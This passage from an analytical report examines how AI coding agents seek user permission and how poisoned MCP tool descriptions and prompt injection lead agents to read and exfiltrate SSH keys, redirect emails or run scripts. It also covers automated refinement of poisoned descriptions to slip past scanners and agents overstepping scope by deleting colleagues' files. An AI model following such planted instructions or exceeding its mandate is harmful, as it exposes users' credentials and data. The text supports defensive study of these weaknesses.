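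The makers' argument is a good one for users who knew what they were agreeing to. Trusting a folder lets the agent work there, but few people would take it to cover a link that leads to the list of keys allowed to log in. Choosing a tool does not cover a later malicious change to it (a rug pull). Those earlier decisions were general, so the argument depends on the final click, the only approval of a particular action.

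### Whether the user saw the action

In the addition experiment, Cursor's dialog did not display the SSH key, so the user never saw what they were approving. In many other sessions, no dialog appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post from August, gives figures for the command-line version of its agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of the rules were very broad. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

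Someone who writes such a rule approves commands that do not exist yet. Wang therefore distinguishes the grant, which the user makes in advance, from the call the agent later makes under it, which the user has not seen.

A user who deliberately turns off the prompts bears more responsibility than one misled by a dialog. But the alternatives are often poor. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to asking the user was often an automatic reviewer over which users had little or no control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some of the users involved had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

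### Whether the user read it

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. By August the company put the figure at 97%. Careful users could also produce rates this high, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99%.

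Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that people do read plans. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands does not measure how many approved commands users should have refused.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

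The danger was in plain view and should have been easy to catch. But the testers were working in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or passwords at risk, and they may have assumed that the organisers would prevent any harm. Anthropic also published the result to support a change in its product. Developers on their own machines might refuse more often, but they would have to refuse several times as often for the prompt to be a reliable safeguard.

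Developers' own accounts are more favourable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. About a third said they checked the file name, which would not have helped against a misleading link.

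In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). A thief needs the agent both to read a secret and to send it, and sending it involves the type of action these developers reviewed least closely.

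Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about permissions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code cannot replace reviewing actions, because an agent can read a password file and send its contents elsewhere without changing any of the project's code.

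Both surveys asked volunteers to describe their own habits, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. Almost half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups were different.

### Why more prompts can mean less scrutiny

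Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, and one request in a thousand is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous request about once in a five-day working week. Spending 15 seconds on each request takes 50 minutes a day and, on most days, catches nothing. Approving without reading gives the same result 999 times out of a thousand, so the user comes to see reading as a waste of time. Psychologists call this loss of attention to a repeated signal habituation, and researchers observed it with browser warnings long before coding agents existed.

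The testers' results fit this pattern. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show each tester a dangerous command, so people who worked through prompts quickly may account for part of the drop. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

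Knowing the risks does not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

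In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The experiment involved 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. The prompts described each action accurately in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

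Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the task. Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but when asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of such actions.

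The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment, and the rules determined which actions its members saw. Some of the extra actions were also harmless, and 88% of the first group were happy for the assistant to call the airport. Still, the experiment makes it doubtful that showing people fewer prompts is enough to restore their attention.

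The participants who decided on every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they faced only 18 decisions and the prompts were about money and messages instead of shell commands.

### Whether the user understood it

A user can read an accurate prompt carefully and still not know what it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script. Approving it allows any code in the script to run. To make an informed decision, the user would have to read the script and perhaps other files it runs. Prompts with too little information contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents.

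Data theft also exploits users' sensible habit of worrying less about actions that only read data. Nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (98.1%) were more willing to allow such actions, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This caution protects files from damage, but an agent only has to read a key to steal it. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. To keep to that rule, they need to know which files are sensitive, and an ordinary settings file may contain a live password.

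People also overestimate how well they can judge an agent's work. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed realistic tasks, such as screening job applicants or handling email, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Beforehand, 75.3% were confident they could spot the risks of AI, but only 8.6% noticed anything wrong and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they paid more attention to how the agent worked than to what it produced. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a laboratory study of 36 people supervising an agent on programming tasks. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects, and some misread the evidence of a defect.

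Neither study tested approval dialogs, so the percentages do not apply to them directly. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and took little effort to check. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to the point about checking. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action, including reading secrets, without close review. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely, but a diff does give the user something concrete to look at. Interruption is harder to use well, because users soon start clicking through warnings that interrupt every action.

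### Whether the approved action is the one that ran

Links, substituted programs and altered requests can make the computer do something other than what the user approved. An approval can also last longer, or cover more agents, than the user expected. In all 20 runs of one of Wang's tests, Claude Code applied a saved rule in a later session without asking again. An agent can also start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of a job. In 18 of 19 runs of another of Wang's tests, the subagent used an approval that the user had given to the first agent.

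Whether these actions exceeded the approval depends on what the user meant. Wang assumes that an approval covers only the session and agent the user gave it for, but acknowledges that a user could intend more. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" probably expects the rule to last. These results are therefore weaker evidence of a broken approval than a dialog that names the wrong file. Claude Code did enforce one of the limits that Wang tested. An agent with permission to fetch pages from one website tried to reach the network with a shell command, and Claude Code blocked it in all 19 runs.

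A click seems to authorise what an attentive person could have learned from the dialog in a reasonable time. A user who reads that a call will send their SSH key to a stranger's server, and allows it, is responsible for the result, but the maker is responsible if the dialog hides the key. The hardest case is when a tired user approves an accurate dialog without reading it. The user has made a mistake, but one the maker could have predicted from its own figures.

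### Consent Integrity

Electronic signing software has a similar problem. The signature applies to data, but the person reads a document that a program displays from that data. If the program displays a different document, the person puts a valid signature on terms they have never seen. Security researchers call protection against this "what you see is what you sign". Some hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, provide this protection through a built-in screen. A protected chip sends the transaction details straight to the screen, so malicious software on the attached computer cannot change what the owner reads.

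Weng's Consent Integrity applies this idea to agents. It has four conditions:

- Truthful rendering: a trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, describes the action on the basis of the action itself.
- Faithfulness: the description includes the facts that matter for security, such as whether the action reads credentials or sends data over the network, even if someone has disguised the command.
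- Trusted path: the agent cannot draw on the dialog, cover it or answer it.
- Binding to execution: the approval allows that exact action and no other.

A wallet's screen is separate from the computer that may be infected, but an agent under an attacker's control also writes the summary its user reads. Asking the agent for more detail does not help, because the attacker influences that answer too. Weng would still let the dialog include the agent's account if it is labelled as untrusted.

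Commands are also harder to describe than payments. A payment has an amount and a recipient, while a shell command may start a script that starts another program, and no analysis can always determine what will happen. Weng therefore requires the mediator to display the important facts it can find. If it cannot determine what an action does, it must report this and must not present the action as safe.

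### The prototype and its trade-off

Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines that analyses commands, writes the descriptions and ties each approval to one action. It computes a digital fingerprint of the approved action and refuses any action with a different one. An approver who relied on the agent's own account would have allowed all 22 malicious examples in a test, while the prototype identified the danger or raised a warning every time. But Weng wrote both the prototype and the examples, so the more useful results come from two public catalogues of commands that other people compiled.

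The first catalogue, GTFOBins, documents ways to abuse ordinary programs. The second, tldr-pages, gives examples of normal use.

| | Documented abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Marked as impossible to inspect | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompted because of a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |

The prototype raised a warning for 90.0% of the abuses, but in most cases it could only warn that it could not inspect the command. It could name a danger in fewer than a third. The 133 abuses that raised no warning varied in seriousness. In 85, the command wrote to a temporary folder, while Weng attributes 21 to real gaps in the analysis.

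All the silent passes involved programs on a trust list. The prototype can let these programs act without a prompt if it finds nothing dangerous in their actions. Most of the warnings about normal commands appeared because a program was missing from that list.

Suppose a developer uses a file-compression program 40 times a day. If the program is not on the list of those allowed to run without a warning, the developer gets 40 warnings a day, all for harmless actions. Adding it to the list stops the warnings, but if a malicious tool later gets the agent to compress a customer database with the same program, that step may also pass without one. A shorter list catches more abuse but produces more prompts, which people then stop reading.

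The 87.0% probably overstates how often a typical developer would see such a warning, because the catalogue covers 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, and most people use a few common programs for most of their work. However, Weng does not claim to have avoided the trade-off, and argues that a mediator cannot avoid it if it only examines actions as they leave the agent.

Weng also assumed, but did not build, two parts that the design needs: a way to route every action through the mediator and a dialog that the agent cannot tamper with. Without the dialog there is no trusted path. Truthful rendering and binding both depend on the routing, because the mediator cannot describe or stop a command that never reaches it. Weng did not test the prototype on a commercial agent or with human users. The definition also does not require the user to understand the description.

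Even a complete version might not cover everything a command does. Wang designed a digital token that ties an approval to a person, agent, session, tool and set of arguments, and checked it against the recorded test runs. The token stopped the subagents and later sessions from using old approvals. It did not stop a test program started by an approved command from opening another file, because every detail in the token still matched.

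### Automatic approval

If people approve prompts without reading them, another option is to stop asking. Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command by default. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software makes these decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

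A language model acting as a classifier makes these decisions, allowing or blocking each action it reviews. As Anthropic described the system in March, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without a check. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

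The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Weng distrusts an agent's description of its own action for the same reason. Removing the results keeps instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier.

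Under these rules, the agent's file-reading tool could open a private key without review, so protection against theft depended mainly on catching the attempt to send the key. In August Anthropic reported that it had added rules about where secrets may go. It has also listed sending code or secrets outside among the actions the classifier should never approve. A user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

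Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the classifier catches dangerous commands better than people do. In the experiment it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline in long sessions. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they stopped only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. People might contribute more if they reviewed only a few difficult cases, but the experiment did not test that.

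The company also has commercial reasons, since agents that do not stop to ask for approval can work unattended for hours. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes.

Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may include more of the work in which a mistake is serious.

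### How often the classifier is wrong

The error rates depend heavily on the kind of action:

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Unwanted actions it allowed | Legitimate actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, March | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went too far, March | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, March | 5.7% | Not measured |
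| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, August | 11% | Not measured |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements, August | 7% | Not reported |
| Operations tasks with incomplete instructions, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier therefore has to determine how much a person's consent covers, which is also the issue in the makers' argument. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably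 a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Yang and colleagues tested this difficulty. In one of their tasks, a user asks an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose files may go. The correct answer, which the researchers took from an existing set of tests, was to delete only the user's own files. When an agent also tried to delete a colleague's files, the automatic checker allowed it. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and OpenAI Codex's approved 93%.

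These rates, which look far worse than Anthropic's, measure something different. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke, so the checkers could not have applied it. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the three checkers allowed only 8% to 26% of these 132 actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Stronger models did not consistently help. Manual approval still has an advantage here if the user reads the prompt, because the user may know that the files belong to a colleague.

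Almost no user request authorises sending passwords to a stranger, which an attacker's planted instructions may tell an agent to do. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded. The classifier contributed little to this result, because only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the latest models even with permission checks turned off. The agents in this test used browser tools, so the result may not apply to poisoned tool descriptions.

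Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands misses 11%. He wants more independent confirmation of the injection results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Outside researchers have bypassed both approval dialogs and classifiers.

Clearer instructions would help with either kind of approval. When Yang and colleagues had the three agents repeat the operations tasks with the limits written into each request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In ordinary work, the user would have to think of those limits beforehand. Yan's participants could settle such questions in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

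## How often models and clients fall for it

Approval dialogs and automatic checks matter only when a model follows an attacker's instructions. To measure how often this happens, researchers use the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic published rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, that ranged from 0% to 78.6%. According to VentureBeat, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

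To compare two rates, a reader needs to know at least these conditions:

- The model, including its version and settings
- The client, including its safeguards and approval prompts
- What the agent has permission to read and send
- How much effort the attacker makes
- How many tries the attacker gets

Permissions alone can decide the result, because an agent that cannot open a key file will not leak the key, whatever its model tries to do. The attacker's effort also matters, because a fixed attack uses the same text against every model, while an adaptive attacker sees what failed and tries something else. A low failure rate against fixed attacks may only mean that the model was trained on similar text. Yang and colleagues, who develop security-testing software at Tencent, therefore treat a model's resistance as a statistical question of how often it fails and under which attacks.

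### Refused, failed or blocked

An unsuccessful attack does not always mean that the model resisted. Suppose a researcher tries to steal a key in 100 runs, with these results:

| What happened | Runs | Did the model follow the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the key | 20 | Yes |
| The client blocked the call | 5 | Yes |
| The model tried, but opened the wrong file | 10 | Yes |
| The model refused and warned the user | 10 | No |
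| The model did the user's task and ignored the attacker | 40 | No |
| The model's output was too garbled to run | 15 | Unclear |

The attack succeeded in 20% of all runs, or 24% excluding garbled runs. With a client that blocked nothing, the attacker would have obtained the key in 25 runs. If the model had also been capable enough to find the right file, the number would have been 35, so a weak model can look safer than it is.

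A refusal with a warning is more useful than silence because the user can then disconnect the malicious server. Reco, a security company, found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly the same safety score in its tests, but 61% of Fable 5's responses were empty, compared with 1% of Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 usually explained why it was refusing. An empty response prevents the theft but gives the user no reason to suspect the tool. It also leaves an outside tester unsure whether the model or a filter around it stopped the attack.

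### MCPTox

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, carried out the first large test of tool poisoning. They took the tool lists of 45 working MCP servers, with 353 tools in total, and added a poisoned tool for each test. Language models helped write the poisoned descriptions and matching user requests, and the researchers reviewed every case by hand. They give the total as 1,348 cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497:

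| Type of attack | Cases | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do, and its description sends the agent to another tool for a harmful action | 224 | 36.7% |
| The user asks for something else, and the description presents the harmful action as a necessary check | 548 | 26.7% |
| The description changes an argument of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient | 725 | 46.7% |

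The researchers tested 16 models in 20 settings, because four models were tested both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model simply did what the user had asked.

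MCPTox records the tool calls that each model requests and counts a success when the model uses a legitimate tool for the malicious action, so its success rate is not a rate of theft. A request to open an SSH key counts even if the key goes no further. A call to the poisoned tool itself counts as a failure, because such a call is easier to notice. In Invariant Labs' addition experiment, however, the key reached the attacker through a call to the poisoned tool. For that kind of theft, MCPTox measures requests to read the key but not its delivery to the attacker. The redirected emails are closer to a complete theft, since the call itself sends the message to the attacker.

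The calculation also leaves out invalid outputs. This is reasonable for comparing how models behave when they work properly, but it makes an unreliable model look more dangerous than it would be in use.

The wording of the malicious instructions made a large difference. When the researchers took instructions that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions, almost none succeeded. In another test, they put an emphatic marker before the malicious instruction. This raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points across all settings, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rate for changed arguments fell from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because the emphasis made the instruction look suspicious. An attacker who saw that result would drop the marker, but the instructions in a fixed benchmark stay the same.

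### Descriptions improved by software

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) automates the attacker's work. One language model writes five versions of a poisoned tool description. A second model judges whether each version looks malicious, and a third acts as the victim, responding to sample requests. A version gains points when the victim model calls the tool the attacker wants it to call, and loses points when the judge flags the description. The process runs for up to three rounds, and the best version from each round is carried into the next.

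The researchers tried the finished descriptions on the 548 MCPTox cases in which the agent never needs to call the poisoned tool. They tested nine models in 12 settings, once each. The success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than with the handwritten descriptions in eight settings. On DeepSeek-V3, for instance, it rose from 44.8% to 78.4%. It hardly changed on DeepSeek-R1, where the handwritten attacks already succeeded 66% of the time.

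The new descriptions were also harder to detect. Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard, running on o1-mini, flagged 17.2% of the handwritten descriptions and 1.0% of the improved ones. Another detection method flagged 77.4% and 31.4%, respectively. Li and colleagues acknowledge that scanners based on stronger models catch more of their descriptions.

Their highest success rate, 84.2%, was against GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and should be treated with some caution. They report that the handwritten attacks succeeded against this model 48.2% of the time, but MCPTox reports 1.2% for what appears to be the same set of cases. In the other 11 settings, the two papers agree to within 11 percentage points. The model or the set-up probably differed, so the improvement on GPT-3.5-turbo is less certain than the improvements elsewhere.

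The method that Li and colleagues call adaptive adjusts a description to models that stand in for the victim and the scanner, then leaves it unchanged. An attacker who could keep revising the description against the actual product would probably do better.

### Whether more capable models are easier to fool

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because tool poisoning exploits their skill at following instructions. Li and colleagues agree, and the ContextLeak researchers made a similar suggestion. The main evidence in MCPTox comes from Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights:

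| Model | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate at every size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Size had no consistent effect. The 14b model was less vulnerable than the 8b, and the 235b model, the largest, was less vulnerable than the 32b. Comparisons between companies do not support the claim that stronger models are more vulnerable either. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, had a rate of 61.8%, against 34.3% for the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Li and colleagues' tests, the most vulnerable model was one of the oldest and weakest.

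The claim is more plausible for weak models. A model that cannot follow a complicated tool description cannot follow an attacker's instructions inside it, so some improvement in skill will make attacks succeed more often. Once a model can carry out an attack, the attack's success rate depends on whether the model can tell that it should not.

Anthropic's results from 2026 show how far the two can separate. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, compares this model from April with two slightly older ones:

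| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, no safeguards | 55.4% | 80.4% | 0.7% |
| Browser, with safeguards | 4.1% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Computer use, one attempt, standard thinking | 14.4% | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Computer use, one attempt, extended thinking | 12.0% | 17.8% | 0.4% |

Opus 4.6 is generally more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and was more vulnerable in every row, as Wang and colleagues would predict. But Mythos Preview is more capable than both, and attacks on it almost never worked, so a more capable model is not necessarily easier to fool. Extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a longer reasoning stage, slightly reduced the attacks' success rate for the two older models, the reverse of what happened with Qwen3.

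Opus 4.6 followed the attacker in four-fifths of the browser tests. Safeguards in the surrounding software stopped most of those attacks, so a developer who uses the model without them gets much less protection. The 0% for Mythos Preview with safeguards also has a margin of error. Its 0.7% rate without safeguards represents one successful attack in 148 cases. If the test with safeguards also had 148 independent cases, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

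### Results since June 2026

Later Claude models have mostly kept this resistance, though not every release improves on the last in every test. Adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's report on Fable 5. Also in June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

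Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, has the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, Anthropic placed it between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so one of those older models did better there.

The September release followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for prompt injection, but that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The second finding is not about tool descriptions, but poisoned tool descriptions often contain false claims of authority.

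Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicates that the model's system card also covers prompt injection in agentic systems. The figures for earlier versions may not apply to Fable 5.2. They also cannot be used to rank Claude against models from OpenAI or Google, because each company chooses its own scenarios, safeguards and number of attempts.

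In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the outside tester veganmosfet (2026) reports ten runs of an attack. The model refused twice and safety classifiers triggered in four runs, but veganmosfet concludes that the agent could still end up running untrusted code. The tester also judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which agrees with Anthropic's own ranking. The ten runs show that the attack was possible, but they are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

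### Training models to resist injection

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by putting malicious instructions into simulated web pages, files and messages, and rewarding the model when it carries on with the user's task. The low rates for recent Claude models suggest that resistance can improve a great deal within months, but Anthropic's overall figures do not separate the effect of this training from that of other changes between models.

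Tool descriptions are a harder problem for this kind of training, because a model has to follow honest ones to do its work. With a web page, it can treat almost any command as suspect and still summarise the page correctly.

In browser and computer-use tests, the attacker's text is in the pages and screens that the agent reads rather than in tool descriptions, so good results do not establish that a model will resist a poisoned tool. The older models that Syed and Yasaei tested were mostly easier to fool through a tool description, though this may not be true of newer ones. A convincing test would give current models poisoned descriptions and let the attacker adapt.

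Developers would also need to test models with legitimate tools. A model that refused every unfamiliar tool would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would want to use it.

### Seven clients compared

A model can behave differently in different clients because each client adds its own instructions and tools and decides which calls to run. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients in November 2025. In the first of four attacks, they used almost the same addition tool as Invariant Labs to try to make the agent read sensitive files. In the other three, they tried to log the user's activity, display a link with a disguised destination, and make the agent download and run a script.

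The researchers rated a client "unsafe" if the attack succeeded undetected, "partial" if it ran with warnings or limits, and "safe" if something prevented it:

| Client | Model listed | Reading files | Logging | Disguised link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
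| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Cursor read both files named in the addition tool's description and passed on their contents, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Cline refused and explained its security concern. These results apply to the late 2025 versions.

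Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because they say they used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every client except Gemini CLI and still got different results. But their list of configurations shows a different model in Langflow, a second model in Cline and an unspecified mix in Cursor. Cursor's poor result could be due to the client, the models it selected, or both.

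Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code allow the fairest comparison between clients because only they used Sonnet 4.5 alone. When reading files, for example, Claude Desktop and Continue were safe, while Claude Code was only partly safe. This is evidence that the client has a modest effect, since each of the three was safe in three tests and unsafe in none. The study gives a single rating for each combination, not a rate over repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

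The researchers also attribute the three safe results on file reading to "model-level refusals" by Sonnet 4.5, and they explain the four safe results on running a script the same way. By their assessment, Continue had no way to detect injection, so its refusal to read the files most likely came from the model.

The clients provided some protection. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, which could not display the disguised link. Continue displayed the link but showed its real address when the user hovered over it. But five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions at all before passing them to the model, and the other two checked them only partially.

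The script test is the hardest to interpret. According to the paper, Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", which may mean the tester asked for it in the conversation. If so, the result shows that the two clients are not cautious about scripts, and the poisoned description may have contributed little.

To find out whether the client or the model matters more, researchers would have to run the same models in every client, with the same permissions, many times. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that a user cannot infer a client's safety from the name of the model it runs.

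### What repeated exposure does to a low rate

Because the model receives a poisoned description in every session, even an attack with a low success rate can become likely to succeed at least once. If each exposure succeeds with probability *p* and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A developer who starts ten sessions every working day reaches 200 exposures in four weeks. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in that time is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

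Exposures are probably not independent, because the result of one likely changes the odds for the next. A developer tends to use the same model, client and tools every day, so a description that fails against that combination on Monday will probably fail on Tuesday for the same reason.

In the computer-use test, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have reached 98% by the 20th attempt and practically 100% by the 200th. Attempts apparently succeeded early in some scenarios but kept failing in others.

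Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack always works against one set-up in a hundred and never against the other 99. The average success rate is still 1%, but a developer picked at random has only a 1% chance of having data stolen after 200 exposures, because 99 out of 100 developers are safe however often they meet the attack. As long as the odds for each set-up stay the same, variation between set-ups can only lower the true figure below the formula's 87%.

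The odds change when an attacker adapts. An attacker who controls a server can replace a description that fails with one that might work, and can test both on their own copy of the client first. A new version of the model or client can also reopen a weakness. Either change could push the risk above 87%, so the formula does not give an upper limit.

Whether successes are independent matters much less to the attacker. If a poisoned tool reaches 10,000 users once each and succeeds 1% of the time, the expected number of victims is 100, even if the successes are concentrated among people with the same client.

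## What has happened outside the laboratory

Since August 2025, security companies have reported enough incidents to compare with the tests, though the evidence varies in strength. In some cases, real people or companies lost credentials, emails or money. In others, someone found malicious material in circulation but no sign of a loss, and in one, researchers attacked other companies' agents to show that it was possible. Microsoft's invoice example does not count as an incident because Microsoft names no victim, and the screenshots that agents published on GitHub involved no attacker. Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

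### Thefts by malicious code

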